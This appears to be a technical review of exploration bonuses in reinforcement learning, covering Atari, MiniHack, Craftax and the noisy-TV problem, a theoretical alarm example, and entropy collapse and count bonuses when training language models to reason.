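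Decoupling had mixed effects on performance. In one of the longest hallways, a standard agent averaged 0.28 over training without a bonus and −0.33 with a count-based one. Decoupling raised the average with the bonus to 0.55. But in a DeepSea grid with 20 rows, where the same bonus had lifted the average from 0 to 0.74, decoupling lowered it to 0.42. Schäfer and colleagues attribute some of the instability to the difference between the two policies, because the second has to learn from situations it would not have reached by itself.

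Decoupling did poorly on Atari when Chen and colleagues adapted it to random network distillation. It was no better overall than a bonus with rescaled task rewards, and on the games where the plain bonus had scored hundreds of times as much as PPO, it averaged only 1.5 times PPO's score. Chen and colleagues were testing a modified version of a rival to their own method, and a version tuned by its inventors might have kept more of the plain bonus's advantage.

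*Deep Learning of Intrinsically Motivated Options in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Bagot, Mets and colleagues, 2022) presents Deep Explore Options, a method in which the main policy learns from the task reward alone but can choose to hand control to an exploring policy for 50 steps. If exploring doesn't lead to reward, the main policy can learn to stop choosing it. The researchers used the same learner and settings as the retest, except for prioritised replay, which did not help their agent, and trained on 11 of the retest's games for 100 million frames.

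The new agent scored about the same as an agent with the ordinary bonus on most games. It scored lower than epsilon-greedy on Gravitar and lower than random network distillation with a fixed weight on Montezuma's Revenge. However, it was very robust. Adding an exploring policy that pursued purely random rewards did no damage in the games tested, and in Pitfall! the main policy learned to ignore explorers that kept losing points. The new agent is therefore a safer way to add a bonus of unknown quality, but it does not raise scores.

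### Why gains vary from game to game

Bonuses did better on hard games in more recent experiments than in the retest. In *RLeXplore* (2024), bonuses lowered scores on Gravitar, as in the retest, but generally improved them on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Seaquest and Venture. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports above-human scores on eight hard games with a single bonus, so the retest's scores no longer show how well agents with bonuses can do. That paper ran the games without random repetition of actions. It compared its bonus with other bonuses and doesn't show how the same agent would have scored without one.

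A bonus may not even need to measure novelty. In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) draw a random list of numbers at the start of each episode and use it to assign an arbitrary reward to every state. The agent sees the list, so it can learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in that episode, and over many episodes it visits very different states. With the same settings for all 57 Atari games tested, this method scored higher overall than plain PPO, noisy networks or random network distillation. The researchers also changed PPO's learning rate and discount factor for their method, so the random rewards may not account for all of the advantage.

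Before the 2022 study, its first author, Eric Chen, had looked for the causes of the uneven results using custom environments that change one feature at a time. Chen's MIT thesis, *Understanding Bonus-Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compared bonuses based on prediction error, state visits and the uncertainty of a learned model. Irrelevant features such as colour could bias where the agents explored. Prediction-based bonuses worked best where the agent could control what changed around it. When the agent could see only part of its surroundings, it could fall into "curiosity traps" that held up exploration. The best bonus for one game may therefore be a poor choice for another, even if both have equally sparse rewards.

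## Craftax: exploration bonuses in worlds that change every episode

An Atari game has the same layout every time it starts, but in many other tasks the layout changes. A household robot may have to work in a different house each day, and the dungeon game NetHack generates new maps for every attempt. The agent then can't rely on what it learned about where things are, and a bonus based on all its past visits may no longer measure anything useful.

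### Old counts in new maps

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared a global bonus, based on all of training, with an episodic one that resets each episode, like the one in Never Give Up. The global bonus was 1/√N, where N counts all past visits to a position on the map, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to each position in an episode.

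Their first test came from MiniHack, a collection of small tasks that use NetHack's rules. The agent had to pass through six rooms to reach a goal, which gave the only reward. Touching a lava wall ended the episode. Without a bonus, agents scored close to zero. The table shows the average reward over five seeds as the number of different maps increased.

| Maps in training | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
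|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new one every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The global bonus fails when there are many maps because the agent has soon visited almost every position on one map or another. If it has stood at a position 10,000 times, the bonus there is 0.01, even if that position is now in a room it has never entered.

The episodic bonus also can do poorly when the map stays the same across episodes. If a fixed map has ten equally long corridors and only one leads to the goal, walking down any of them earns the same episodic bonus, so the agent has no reason to try a different one next time. A global bonus shrinks in each corridor the agent has explored, which encourages it to try the others. In a MiniHack task with many dead ends and a single map, the agent earned 0.96 with the global bonus and 0.10 with the episodic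 one.

Global bonuses can also work in new maps if the agent counts something that means the same thing in every map. NetHack, for example, displays messages such as "You see here a key". When Henaff and colleagues counted messages instead of positions in the six-room task, the score with the global bonus rose from 0.00 to 0.99. However, they chose these features by hand, which takes a good deal of knowledge about the task.

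### Old bonuses with an episodic term

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent looks for keys, doors and goals, usually in a new layout each episode. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022) tested four bonuses on five MiniGrid tasks, using PPO and three runs per setting. With a bonus based on visit counts over all of training, the agent solved only the two easiest tasks within the training limit. It solved all five when the researchers also reduced the bonus for repeat visits within an episode. The same change to random network distillation raised the number of solved tasks from three to five.

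This also changed the ranking of the bonuses. RIDE, a 2020 method that rewards actions with a large effect on the agent's surroundings, had seemed better than the older curiosity module, but it included an episodic term. Andres and colleagues gave both methods the same term, which either reduced the bonus for repeat visits or limited it to first visits, and the curiosity module learned faster in seven of ten comparisons. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from one simple addition that also works with older bonuses.

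Counting still requires the agent to recognise when it has seen something before. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gave MiniGrid agents either a compact code for the objects in view or an ordinary colour image. With the compact code, agents using global counts learned fastest on all the tasks and solved a large key-and-door task that plain PPO didn't. Global counts may have worked here because the same small view can occur in many layouts. With images, the researchers had to compress each one into a short code before counting it, and the count bonus did poorly on most tasks. Performance fell less with an entropy bonus, which doesn't depend on recognising states, and it did slightly better than counting on two tasks.

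### E3B's elliptical bonus

MiniHack's observations include a clock, so no two observations in an episode are identical. NovelD, a bonus given only for first visits, therefore failed. When it counted only positions, it did well on navigation tasks but failed every task that required a skill, such as using a magical object. Counting only messages roughly reversed these results.

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, designed a method called E3B that doesn't need a hand-picked feature. It describes each state s by the same kind of learned features φ(s) as the curiosity module, which have no reason to include the clock. The bonus at step t is

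b(s_t) = φ(s_t)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s_t), where C = Σ φ(s_i)φ(s_i)ᵀ + λI

The sum covers the earlier steps of the current episode, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that ensures C has an inverse. C measures how far the episode's states have spread in each direction. This spread can be pictured as an ellipse around those states, and states outside the ellipse get a larger bonus.

Suppose that φ has two numbers, λ is 1, and the agent has visited three states with features (1, 0). C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another state with features (1, 0) gets a bonus of 1/4, a state with features (0, 1) gets 1, and a state in between, with features (0.6, 0.8), gets 0.36/4 + 0.64 = 0.73. If each state had its own feature, the bonus would be roughly one divided by the number of visits to that state in the episode, so E3B extends episodic counting to states that are similar but not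 identical.

Across 16 MiniHack tasks with sparse reward, E3B did significantly better overall than random network distillation, the curiosity module, RIDE and every version of NovelD. It did much worse when Henaff and colleagues computed the ellipse from all of training instead of the current episode. Multiplying E3B's bonus by the one from random network distillation raised the record on the same tasks again in the 2023 study. Better bonuses therefore improved results here, unlike in the Atari retest, but these tasks are short and give no reward until the agent succeeds.

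### A billion steps of Craftax

Craftax is a much larger game, with nine floors and a new world in every episode. The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights monsters, and must find a ladder to reach each deeper floor. There are 65 achievements, and the agent earns a reward the first time it completes each one in an episode, up to a total of 226. It also loses 0.1 reward for each point of damage and regains 0.1 for each point it recovers. One of the designers needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement for the first time.

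*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared five agents: plain PPO, PPO with a memory that carries information from step to step, and PPO with one of three exploration bonuses (random network distillation, the curiosity module or E3B). Each agent trained for a billion steps, the equivalent of more than six years of continuous human play, with ten seeds per agent. None of the bonuses raised the score, and E3B significantly lowered it.

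Memory raised the score. The agent with memory entered the dungeon below the surface more often than the others, which gave it access to more valuable achievements, but it almost never reached the next floor. Training it for ten billion steps, with four seeds, barely improved its performance. Training more often on worlds where the agent seemed to have the most left to gain also worked better than choosing worlds at random, so the score could still rise without an exploration bonus.

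Matthews and colleagues suggest that the task reward is already dense enough to learn from, so a bonus may only distract the agent. This is a good explanation for the basic achievements, most of which PPO mastered quickly. No agent made any progress on the hardest achievements, and the explanation is less convincing there because the reward for them is still sparse.

### Dense reward for the wrong thing

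*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tests the same idea in a controlled setting. In the main task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends, so the agent has to discover the path and remember it. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts without and with E3B, averaged over ten seeds. GRU is the type of memory the Craftax agent had, and RetNet is a newer type.

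| Reward | RetNet | GRU | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal only | 16 → 56 | 14 → 18 | 6 → 0 |
| Goal, plus progress along the path | 75 → 61 | 31 → 18 | 5 → 1 |
| Goal, plus re-entering known squares | 7 → 55 | 3 → 18 | 1 → 0 |
| Goal, minus a small cost for wrong steps | 0 → 55 | 0 → 17 | 0 → 0 |

E3B lowered success when the dense reward marked progress along the path, but helped a great deal when the reward was given just as often for something useless. A dense reward therefore makes a bonus redundant only if it also helps the agent learn what the task requires. For both agents with memory, rewarding progress without E3B worked better than combining E3B with any of the rewards, so a designer who can recognise progress may do better to reward it directly.

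The last column suggests another reason for the Craftax result. E3B reduced the memoryless agent's success from 6% to zero, presumably because exploring helps little if the agent forgets what it finds. None of the five Craftax agents had both memory and a bonus. Adding a bonus to the one with memory would test this explanation, but the gain could be small, since E3B raised GRU's success by only 4 points on the invisible path. E3B helped GRU far more on a task where the agent had to find an object and remember it until a later junction, raising success from 50% (chance) to 92%. However, that task required the agent to remember only one fact, while Craftax requires many.

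### A neglected plant and a deadly dungeon

The total score also doesn't show that the agent with E3B ate a plant more often than any other agent. Eating a plant was perhaps the hardest achievement in Crafter, the simpler game that Craftax extends, and the Craftax agent with memory ignored it entirely. The bonus did change how the agent explored, but the reward it gained from this didn't make up for the reward it lost elsewhere.

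Matthews and colleagues had also changed the task reward beforehand to encourage exploration. In early experiments, every achievement was worth 1. Monsters usually killed the agent soon after it entered the dungeon, so it learned to stay out. The designers then made achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 according to difficulty. A perfect player would complete them all under either reward, but a weaker one now has a reason to give up easy achievements on the surface for harder ones underground. The agent with memory made this trade, and its success rate at defeating zombies, which live only on the surface, fell during training. The experiment therefore measures what a bonus adds to the revised reward. Matthews and colleagues report no scores for the original reward, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

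A bonus might have helped more with the original reward. The last row of the table describes a similar trap, in which a small penalty for wrong steps led every agent to stay on squares it had learned were safe. E3B got the agents with memory moving again, and so did NovelD, although its bonus was only about a third of the penalty.

### RePPO and the best of several tries

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, repeated part of the Craftax experiment and added a method that explores without any bonus. Their argument is that exploration is worthwhile only because an agent will get to try again. They therefore score a policy by the best result it would get in several tries. (Researchers have since trained language models with similar objectives.)

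Suppose that one of two buttons pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and that the right-hand button is the paying one with a probability of 75%. With a single try, the best policy is always to press the right-hand button, for an average of 0.75. With two tries, if p is the probability of pressing the right-hand button each time, the expected best result is

0.75 · [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25 · (1 − p²)

This is highest at p = 0.75, where it equals 0.81. Always pressing the same button still gives 0.75, because the second press can't improve on the first. Some randomness is now optimal, even though the reward includes no bonus for it.

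An agent usually can't return to the same moment in a game and try again, so RePPO, a version of PPO, uses estimated Q-values to calculate what the best of m tries would be worth. m doesn't have to be a whole number, and values slightly above 1 worked best. Setting m above 1 makes the agent slower to commit to the better action, even when it is certain which action that is. With m at 1.2 and a 99% probability of choosing the better action, the incentive to raise that probability further is about half as strong as in ordinary training.

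The results are percentages of Craftax's maximum reward after a billion steps, averaged over five seeds.

| Agent | No entropy bonus | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31 | 11.66 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 9.62 | 11.68 |
| PPO with Q-values | 9.31 | 11.85 |
| RePPO, m = 1.2 | 11.87 | not tested |
| RePPO, m = 1.4 | 10.79 | not tested |

The entropy bonus added 2.35 points to plain PPO, or about 5 units of reward, roughly the value of one advanced achievement. The novelty bonus from random network distillation added 0.31 points without the entropy bonus and 0.02 with it, both well within the variation between seeds. Without an entropy bonus, PPO's choices became nearly deterministic within the first tenth of training, so a little randomness may have been the only exploration aid these agents could use. These results are good evidence that the novelty bonus was redundant,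 although the researchers tested it at only one weight.

At its better setting, RePPO matched PPO with Q-values and an entropy bonus, which is the closest comparison. RePPO doesn't use the bonus but still needs tuning, since raising m from 1.2 to 1.4 lowered the score by about a point.

Even an entropy bonus can cause too much exploration. Nishimori and colleagues also tested ten Atari games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore despite their dense rewards. PPO did better on these games without the entropy bonus, and RePPO did best with m at 0.9 or 1.0, which means no extra exploration.

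### The best scores since

Craftax remains unsolved. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best agent, built by Gautier Hamon in 2024, averages 18% of the maximum reward. Hamon's agent used PPO with a transformer as its memory, so the record, like the gain in the original experiment, came from better memory. According to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), no trained agent is known to have gone beyond the first four of the nine levels.

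The difficulty is now mostly in the later achievements. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) trained an agent to pursue whichever goal it is given. When tested after a billion steps, the agent collected wood in every attempt and stone in 96%, but a sapphire or a ruby in only 1%.

More training has helped in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter with a single floor and 22 achievements. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained PPO for 100 billion steps and found that gains began to diminish at around 10 billion. At that point the agent completed almost every achievement in each episode, but it found a diamond in only 35% of episodes and struggled to eat a plant. Both achievements come at the end of a chain of others, so the agent has far fewer chances to practise them.

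## The alarm and the screen: bonuses that pay for noise

A bonus for prediction errors works only if the errors shrink as the agent learns, and errors caused by true randomness never do. An agent that earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next image can keep earning it indefinitely by watching a television showing static, so staying there may bring it the most reward. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards in 1991.

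### A television in the maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning became much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

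Even a perfect model of the environment can't predict a random outcome. With such a model, the expected bonus equals the entropy of the next observation, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random. A fair coin toss gives an expected bonus of one bit, however many tosses the agent has already seen. The same problem can arise without randomness. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm that gets stuck playing with a bunch of keys because the movement of each key is extremely hard to predict.

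Burda and colleagues built the maze with the television because they had not seen this problem in ordinary video games. Most tests of the remedies also use noise that researchers added, so the results provide little evidence of how often the problem arises elsewhere.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to predict only features that describe things the agent can affect, as the curiosity module does. This filters out a television that plays by itself, but it fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the agent's own actions then cause the random images. Random network distillation has a fixed target output for each screen, so a television that flips between a few images doesn't trap the agent. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that an endless series of new images still could.

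An older idea is to reward learning progress, the amount by which the model's predictions improve. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives the reward as

r = log p_new(s′) − log p_old(s′)

where p_old(s′) and p_new(s′) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the observed next state before and after learning from it. If learning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. For a fair coin it stays at 0.5 and the reward is zero. The difficulty is that the agent has to evaluate the same step twice. The paper shows that, in general environments, this rules out computing the reward from the prediction errors of an in-context learner, a model that learns from the history in its input.

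Pathak and colleagues train an ensemble of five models that start with different weights and learn from different samples of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of the models' predictions. Suppose a pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random. With enough data, every model predicts 0.5, so the bonus disappears even though each prediction is still wrong by 0.5. In the maze from the 2018 experiment, this bonus did about as well as the prediction-error bonus when there was no television, and better when there was one.

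*Beyond Noisy-TVs* compared these ideas on a version of Mountain Car with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. The table shows what percentage of 100 position-speed combinations the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with the curiosity module's features | 91 | 13 |
| Random network distillation | 46 | 28 |
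| Ensemble disagreement | 91 | 61 |
| Learning progress | 77 | 67 |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but it explored less than the ensemble when there was no noise. Its 6-point lead in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between runs. A designer who expects little randomness may therefore lose more by using learning progress than from the noise itself. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) reports a clearer advantage in a simulated 3D world, where an agent rewarded for progress learned a better model of its surroundings than agents using random network distillation or disagreement.

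Combining a noise-robust bonus with another bonus can remove its robustness. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) added noise that depended on the agent's actions to three MiniGrid tasks. Agents kept succeeding with two ensemble-based bonuses, but their success fell almost to zero with random network distillation, the curiosity module or E3B. It also fell almost to zero with ensemble disagreement multiplied by E3B. In a button puzzle, however, agents using this combination explored more with noise than without it, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

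### Paying for information

Learning progress and disagreement both try to separate what the agent could still learn from what is random. Information gain does this directly. The agent starts with a probability for each possible version of its environment, updates these probabilities after every observation, and earns a bonus for the change:

information gain = Σ p_new(w) · log₂ [p_new(w) / p_old(w)]

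The sum runs over the possible versions w. If there are two equally likely versions and an observation shows which is real, the gain is 1 · log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. A coin toss with known odds changes none of the probabilities, so it earns no bonus. The bonus also fades as the agent learns, which *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes as essential.

Information gain is hard to compute exactly because the agent can't keep a probability for every possible setting of a large neural network. Joseph and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble and subtract what the agent would already have learned from earlier steps of the same planned path. Their bonus had the best overall score on twelve tasks, five of them with added noise, but they tested it only with agents that plan about 15 steps ahead.

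### An alarm that may never ring

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, asked whether an agent that maximised its bonus perfectly would explore well. In their main example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action commits it permanently to inspecting the machine or playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If it plays, the display keeps showing digits and colours but reveals nothing about the alarm. The agent knows from the start that the buttons control the digit and a fair coin decides the colour. Display readings alternate with alarm readings, which show whether the alarm is ringing at that moment, whichever action the agent chose.

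Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by whether a rule can turn the history collected by one into an imitation of the history the other would have collected. The rule may use random numbers, but it can't depend on which version of the machine is real. The first policy explores at least as well as the second if, given enough time, the imitation can be as accurate as desired for every possible version. It explores strictly better if the second policy's history can't be used to imitate the first's in the same way.

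An agent that inspects passes this test because it can copy its alarm readings and imitate the display it never saw by tossing coins. An agent that plays can't reproduce the inspection result. After 1,000 silent readings, the alarm might ring at the next one or never. The history is the same in both cases, so any rule for guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the smallest possible error is (1 − s)/2.

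This standard is demanding because it considers the worst case. Viteri and colleagues give the alarm a 50% chance of never ringing, and if it does ring, each further delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent readings, the chance that it will still ring is only about 1 in 1,000. The playing agent is then almost certain of the answer, but for any waiting time, the alarm rings later in some versions of the machine.

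### Why the display earns more

The count bonus in this example is

bonus = 1/√(N + 1)

where N is the number of times the agent has already seen the same reading. (This is a simple case of the pseudo-counts used on Montezuma's Revenge.) There are four possible readings, 0 to 3, and each repeat of a reading pays less than the last.

Suppose the alarm stays silent for the first 101 readings. After inspection, the dark display and the silent alarm both read 0, so the agent sees at least 100 zeros, worth 18.6, and its total is at most 19.6. If the agent plays and keeps pressing the button for the higher digit, it sees about 50 zeros from the alarm, 25 twos and 25 threes, worth 12.8, 8.6 and 8.6, for a total of about 30. The bonus for each value shrinks separately, so the agent earns more by spreading its experience over several values, even when it learns nothing from them. Viteri and colleagues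 prove that for any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the expected total skips inspection.

A reward for surprise has the same flaw. The agent receives −log₂ q for a reading to which it gave probability q. The table compares this reward with information gain, both in expected bits.

| Reading | Surprise, inspecting | Surprise, playing | Information, inspecting | Information, playing |
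|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each display reading | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First alarm reading | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| All later alarm readings together | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.5 | 1.19 |

The inspection result and a meaningless random reading from the display are equally surprising, and each further reading adds another bit. For every discount factor below 1, a policy maximises this reward if and only if it never inspects.

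Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence what it will observe. While the display is on, the choice of button determines the digit, so the agent's empowerment is one bit. Inspecting ends that control, so the best policies again never inspect.

### When rewards for changing beliefs work

Information gain is one of two belief-based rewards for which Viteri and colleagues prove a general guarantee. The other, Brier gain, adds up the squared changes in the probabilities. With either, a policy that explores strictly better always earns a higher expected total, provided that:

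- the possible environments, actions and observations are finite in number;
- the agent initially gives every possible environment a probability above zero;
- the total covers unlimited time without discounting.

The guarantee holds even if no policy can identify the real environment with certainty. It also covers other rewards whose total equals the expected increase in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. Such a function roughly measures how certain the agent is.

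The alarm breaks the first condition because it has infinitely many possible delays. In the table, the undiscounted information gain totals 2 bits whether the agent inspects or plays. But inspecting provides the information sooner, so any discount factor below 1 makes it the best choice.

Other measures of belief change can fail even with finitely many environments. Suppose there are 16 equally likely environments, identified by four unknown bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals three in turn and never the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, revealing all four bits at once earns 15/16 for the real environment and 15 · 1/16 for the others, or 1.875 in total. Each bit revealed separately earns 1, so the less informative action earns 3. Information gain correctly gives 4 bits to the first action and 3 to the second.

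Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that directly penalises errors in reproducing other policies' experience. It rewards every strict improvement even with infinitely many environments, but no algorithm can compute it for every policy. They tested simplified versions on 22 small sets of environments, with policies limited to three steps. The version that minimised the average error had a smaller worst-case error than Brier gain on 18 sets, tied on two and did worse on two. An earlier benchmark that measured success differently produced no wins, five ties and five losses, so the practical advantage is uncertain.

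### What better optimisation can't repair

An agent that chooses its first action at random inspects one time in three, because one button inspects and two play. Its error in reproducing the inspection result is 1/3. If it is trained to maximise the count bonus perfectly over a long run, it never inspects and the error rises to 1/2. The designer has to change the bonus to lower the error, because the policy is already the best one for that bonus and more training or a better learning algorithm can't help.

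That conclusion applies only where the bonus favours the wrong policy. In the maze with the television, longer training helped some agents, which also had a task reward for reaching the goal. The alarm example has no task reward. Adding a large enough reward for knowing the answer could make inspection worthwhile despite the bonus.

The result also concerns ideal maximisers, whose policies Viteri and colleagues derived without training any agents. A real agent might inspect in some training episodes and keep what it learned, even if its final policy always plays. Much of the conflict arises because inspection switches off the display for good, but many environments let an agent do one thing and then the other. The proof for the count bonus uses exact counts of four readings, so it doesn't show how the learned density models used on Atari would behave.

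## Exploration bonuses in training language models to reason

In games, an exploration bonus helps most when the agent has found no reward at all. A language model usually starts reinforcement learning in a better position, because it has already learned enough from text to answer many training questions some of the time. Exploration tends to become a problem later, as training makes successful answers more likely and the model tries fewer alternatives. It may then stop producing the unusual attempts that would have solved harder questions.

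Single-answer accuracy can hide this loss, so researchers also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a question has a 10% chance of being right, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%. A second model has a 30% chance of solving any question on each attempt, so its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is 97%. Training that turned the second model into the first would raise pass@1 but lower pass@10.

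### How fast the variety disappears

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards. They tracked the entropy of each model's choice of the next token (a short piece of text). The first 200 of 2,400 updates produced 76% of the improvement and 73% of the fall in entropy. Researchers call this early fall to near zero "entropy collapse". The last 1,600 updates produced less than 7% of the improvement.

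Cui and colleagues fitted accuracy R to entropy H with the curve

R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.7, for example, accuracy is 37% when entropy is 0.5, 48% when it is 0.1 and 50% when it reaches zero. A model with little entropy left therefore has little improvement left. Using the first 36 training steps, they could predict accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

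The good fit doesn't prove that falling entropy causes the plateau, because a model that has learned the right answers will also be more certain of them. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that researchers using other models or training data have seen different patterns.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) gives more direct evidence of harm. It compares how many training questions a model solved at least once during reinforcement learning with how many the untrained model solved in the same number of attempts. The model in training was ahead at first but eventually had solved fewer questions in total. It also produced fewer different answers to the questions it had not solved. Those questions gave no learning signal of their own, because none of the model's answers to them were correct, so the result suggests that learning to repeat correct answers to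 other questions had narrowed its attempts at these too.

### Keeping entropy up

An entropy bonus helped PPO on Craftax, but Cui and colleagues found the standard versions ineffective with language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of several training runs, offers a possible explanation. It reports that a bonus applied to every token had no stable setting, because entropy was collapsing only at some tokens while the bonus raised it at all of them.

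Cui and colleagues showed that entropy falls when training mostly rewards tokens that already have a high probability. If the model gives a token a probability of 90% and the answer turns out well, training might raise that to 95%, which lowers the entropy of a two-way choice from 0.33 to 0.20. If a token with a probability of 10% leads to a good answer and rises to 20%, entropy increases from 0.33 to 0.50. Their two remedies limit updates at the tokens that lower entropy. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes at the ones with the strongest effect. Both are meant to do the job of an exploration bonus without adding a reward.

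The baseline was GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer with its group's average. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to the method in a training library's documentation, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 6.4 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained about 15 points on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a hard American mathematics competition.

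Other researchers found smaller gains. In *LAD*, Li and Li (2026) compared the methods on six mathematics benchmarks, where GRPO averaged 37.3%, Clip-Cov 38.3% and KL-Cov 38.5%. A third method, from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), scored 38.1%. It adds an entropy term to the learning signal because words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy. On coding, Clip-Cov raised a competition rating from 1,355 to 1,473, but KL-Cov lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 32.5% to 29.5%. Li and Li were testing these methods as rivals to their own, which averaged 40.1% on mathematics, so they had less reason to make them perform as well as possible.

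More entropy also doesn't reliably mean better results. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), no ranking of the methods held across model sizes and measures. Clip-Cov had the best average with the 3B model and KL-Cov with the 7B model. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, gave the most accurate single answers on one benchmark but had a lower pass@64 than KL-Cov. Another method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7B model answered 71% of that benchmark's questions correctly. In one Clip-Cov run, the score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as answers grew to the length limit.

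Part of the collapse in entropy comes from the learning algorithm. GRPO clips its updates, limiting how far one update can change a token's probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping updates that favour a token lowers entropy, while clipping those that disfavour it raises entropy. A designer can therefore counteract the collapse without a bonus by adjusting the clipping settings that plain GRPO already has.

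### Counting final answers

Using a count-based bonus requires choosing what to count. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the question plus all the text written so far. Long texts almost never repeat exactly, so counting them is as useless as counting raw Atari screens. Song and colleagues instead count final answers, which do repeat. Even after many attempts, their models averaged fewer than 50 different answers per question.

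The researchers' first bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is how often the model has given that answer to that question. They apply it only to the reasoning, not the final answer, so the model can't earn it by attaching an odd answer to its usual reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B and tested both on four sets of competition problems. The bonus helped the models solve more training questions, but it clearly improved test results only for Llama trained on the easier training set.

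Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus led to wasted effort on answers already known to be wrong. Repeat visits are useful in a game with random rewards, but a given answer to a mathematics question is always right or always wrong, so one check is enough. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is 0.5 for a new answer, zero for one seen four times and −0.3 for one seen 25 times. Averaged over three seeds, this version beat GRPO for almost every k from 1 to 32. It also reduced the over-optimisation seen with plain GRPO, under which Llama did worse on the tests after 700 training steps than after 100.

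Another version penalises answers that repeat within the same batch. Its best scores were similar, but answers stayed more varied to the end of training. In groups of eight answers to unsolved questions, Qwen averaged 4.8 different answers with GRPO, 4.9 with the historical count and 5.4 with the batch penalty. The historical count barely changed this number because it only compares answers with earlier ones, so a model can earn the bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times.

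### Novel solutions and the best of k

Researchers have also adapted curiosity bonuses from games. Song and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Gao and others that applies random network distillation to reasoning. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, by Dai and others, that derives a novelty reward from a critic, a network that estimates how well an answer will do, with several output heads. *ExTra*'s own bonus needs no extra training. A small existing model turns each solution into a list of numbers, which is used to measure how similar solutions are. For a correct solution, the bonus is 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier solution to the same question, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a bonus of 0.1. Wrong solutions get no bonus.

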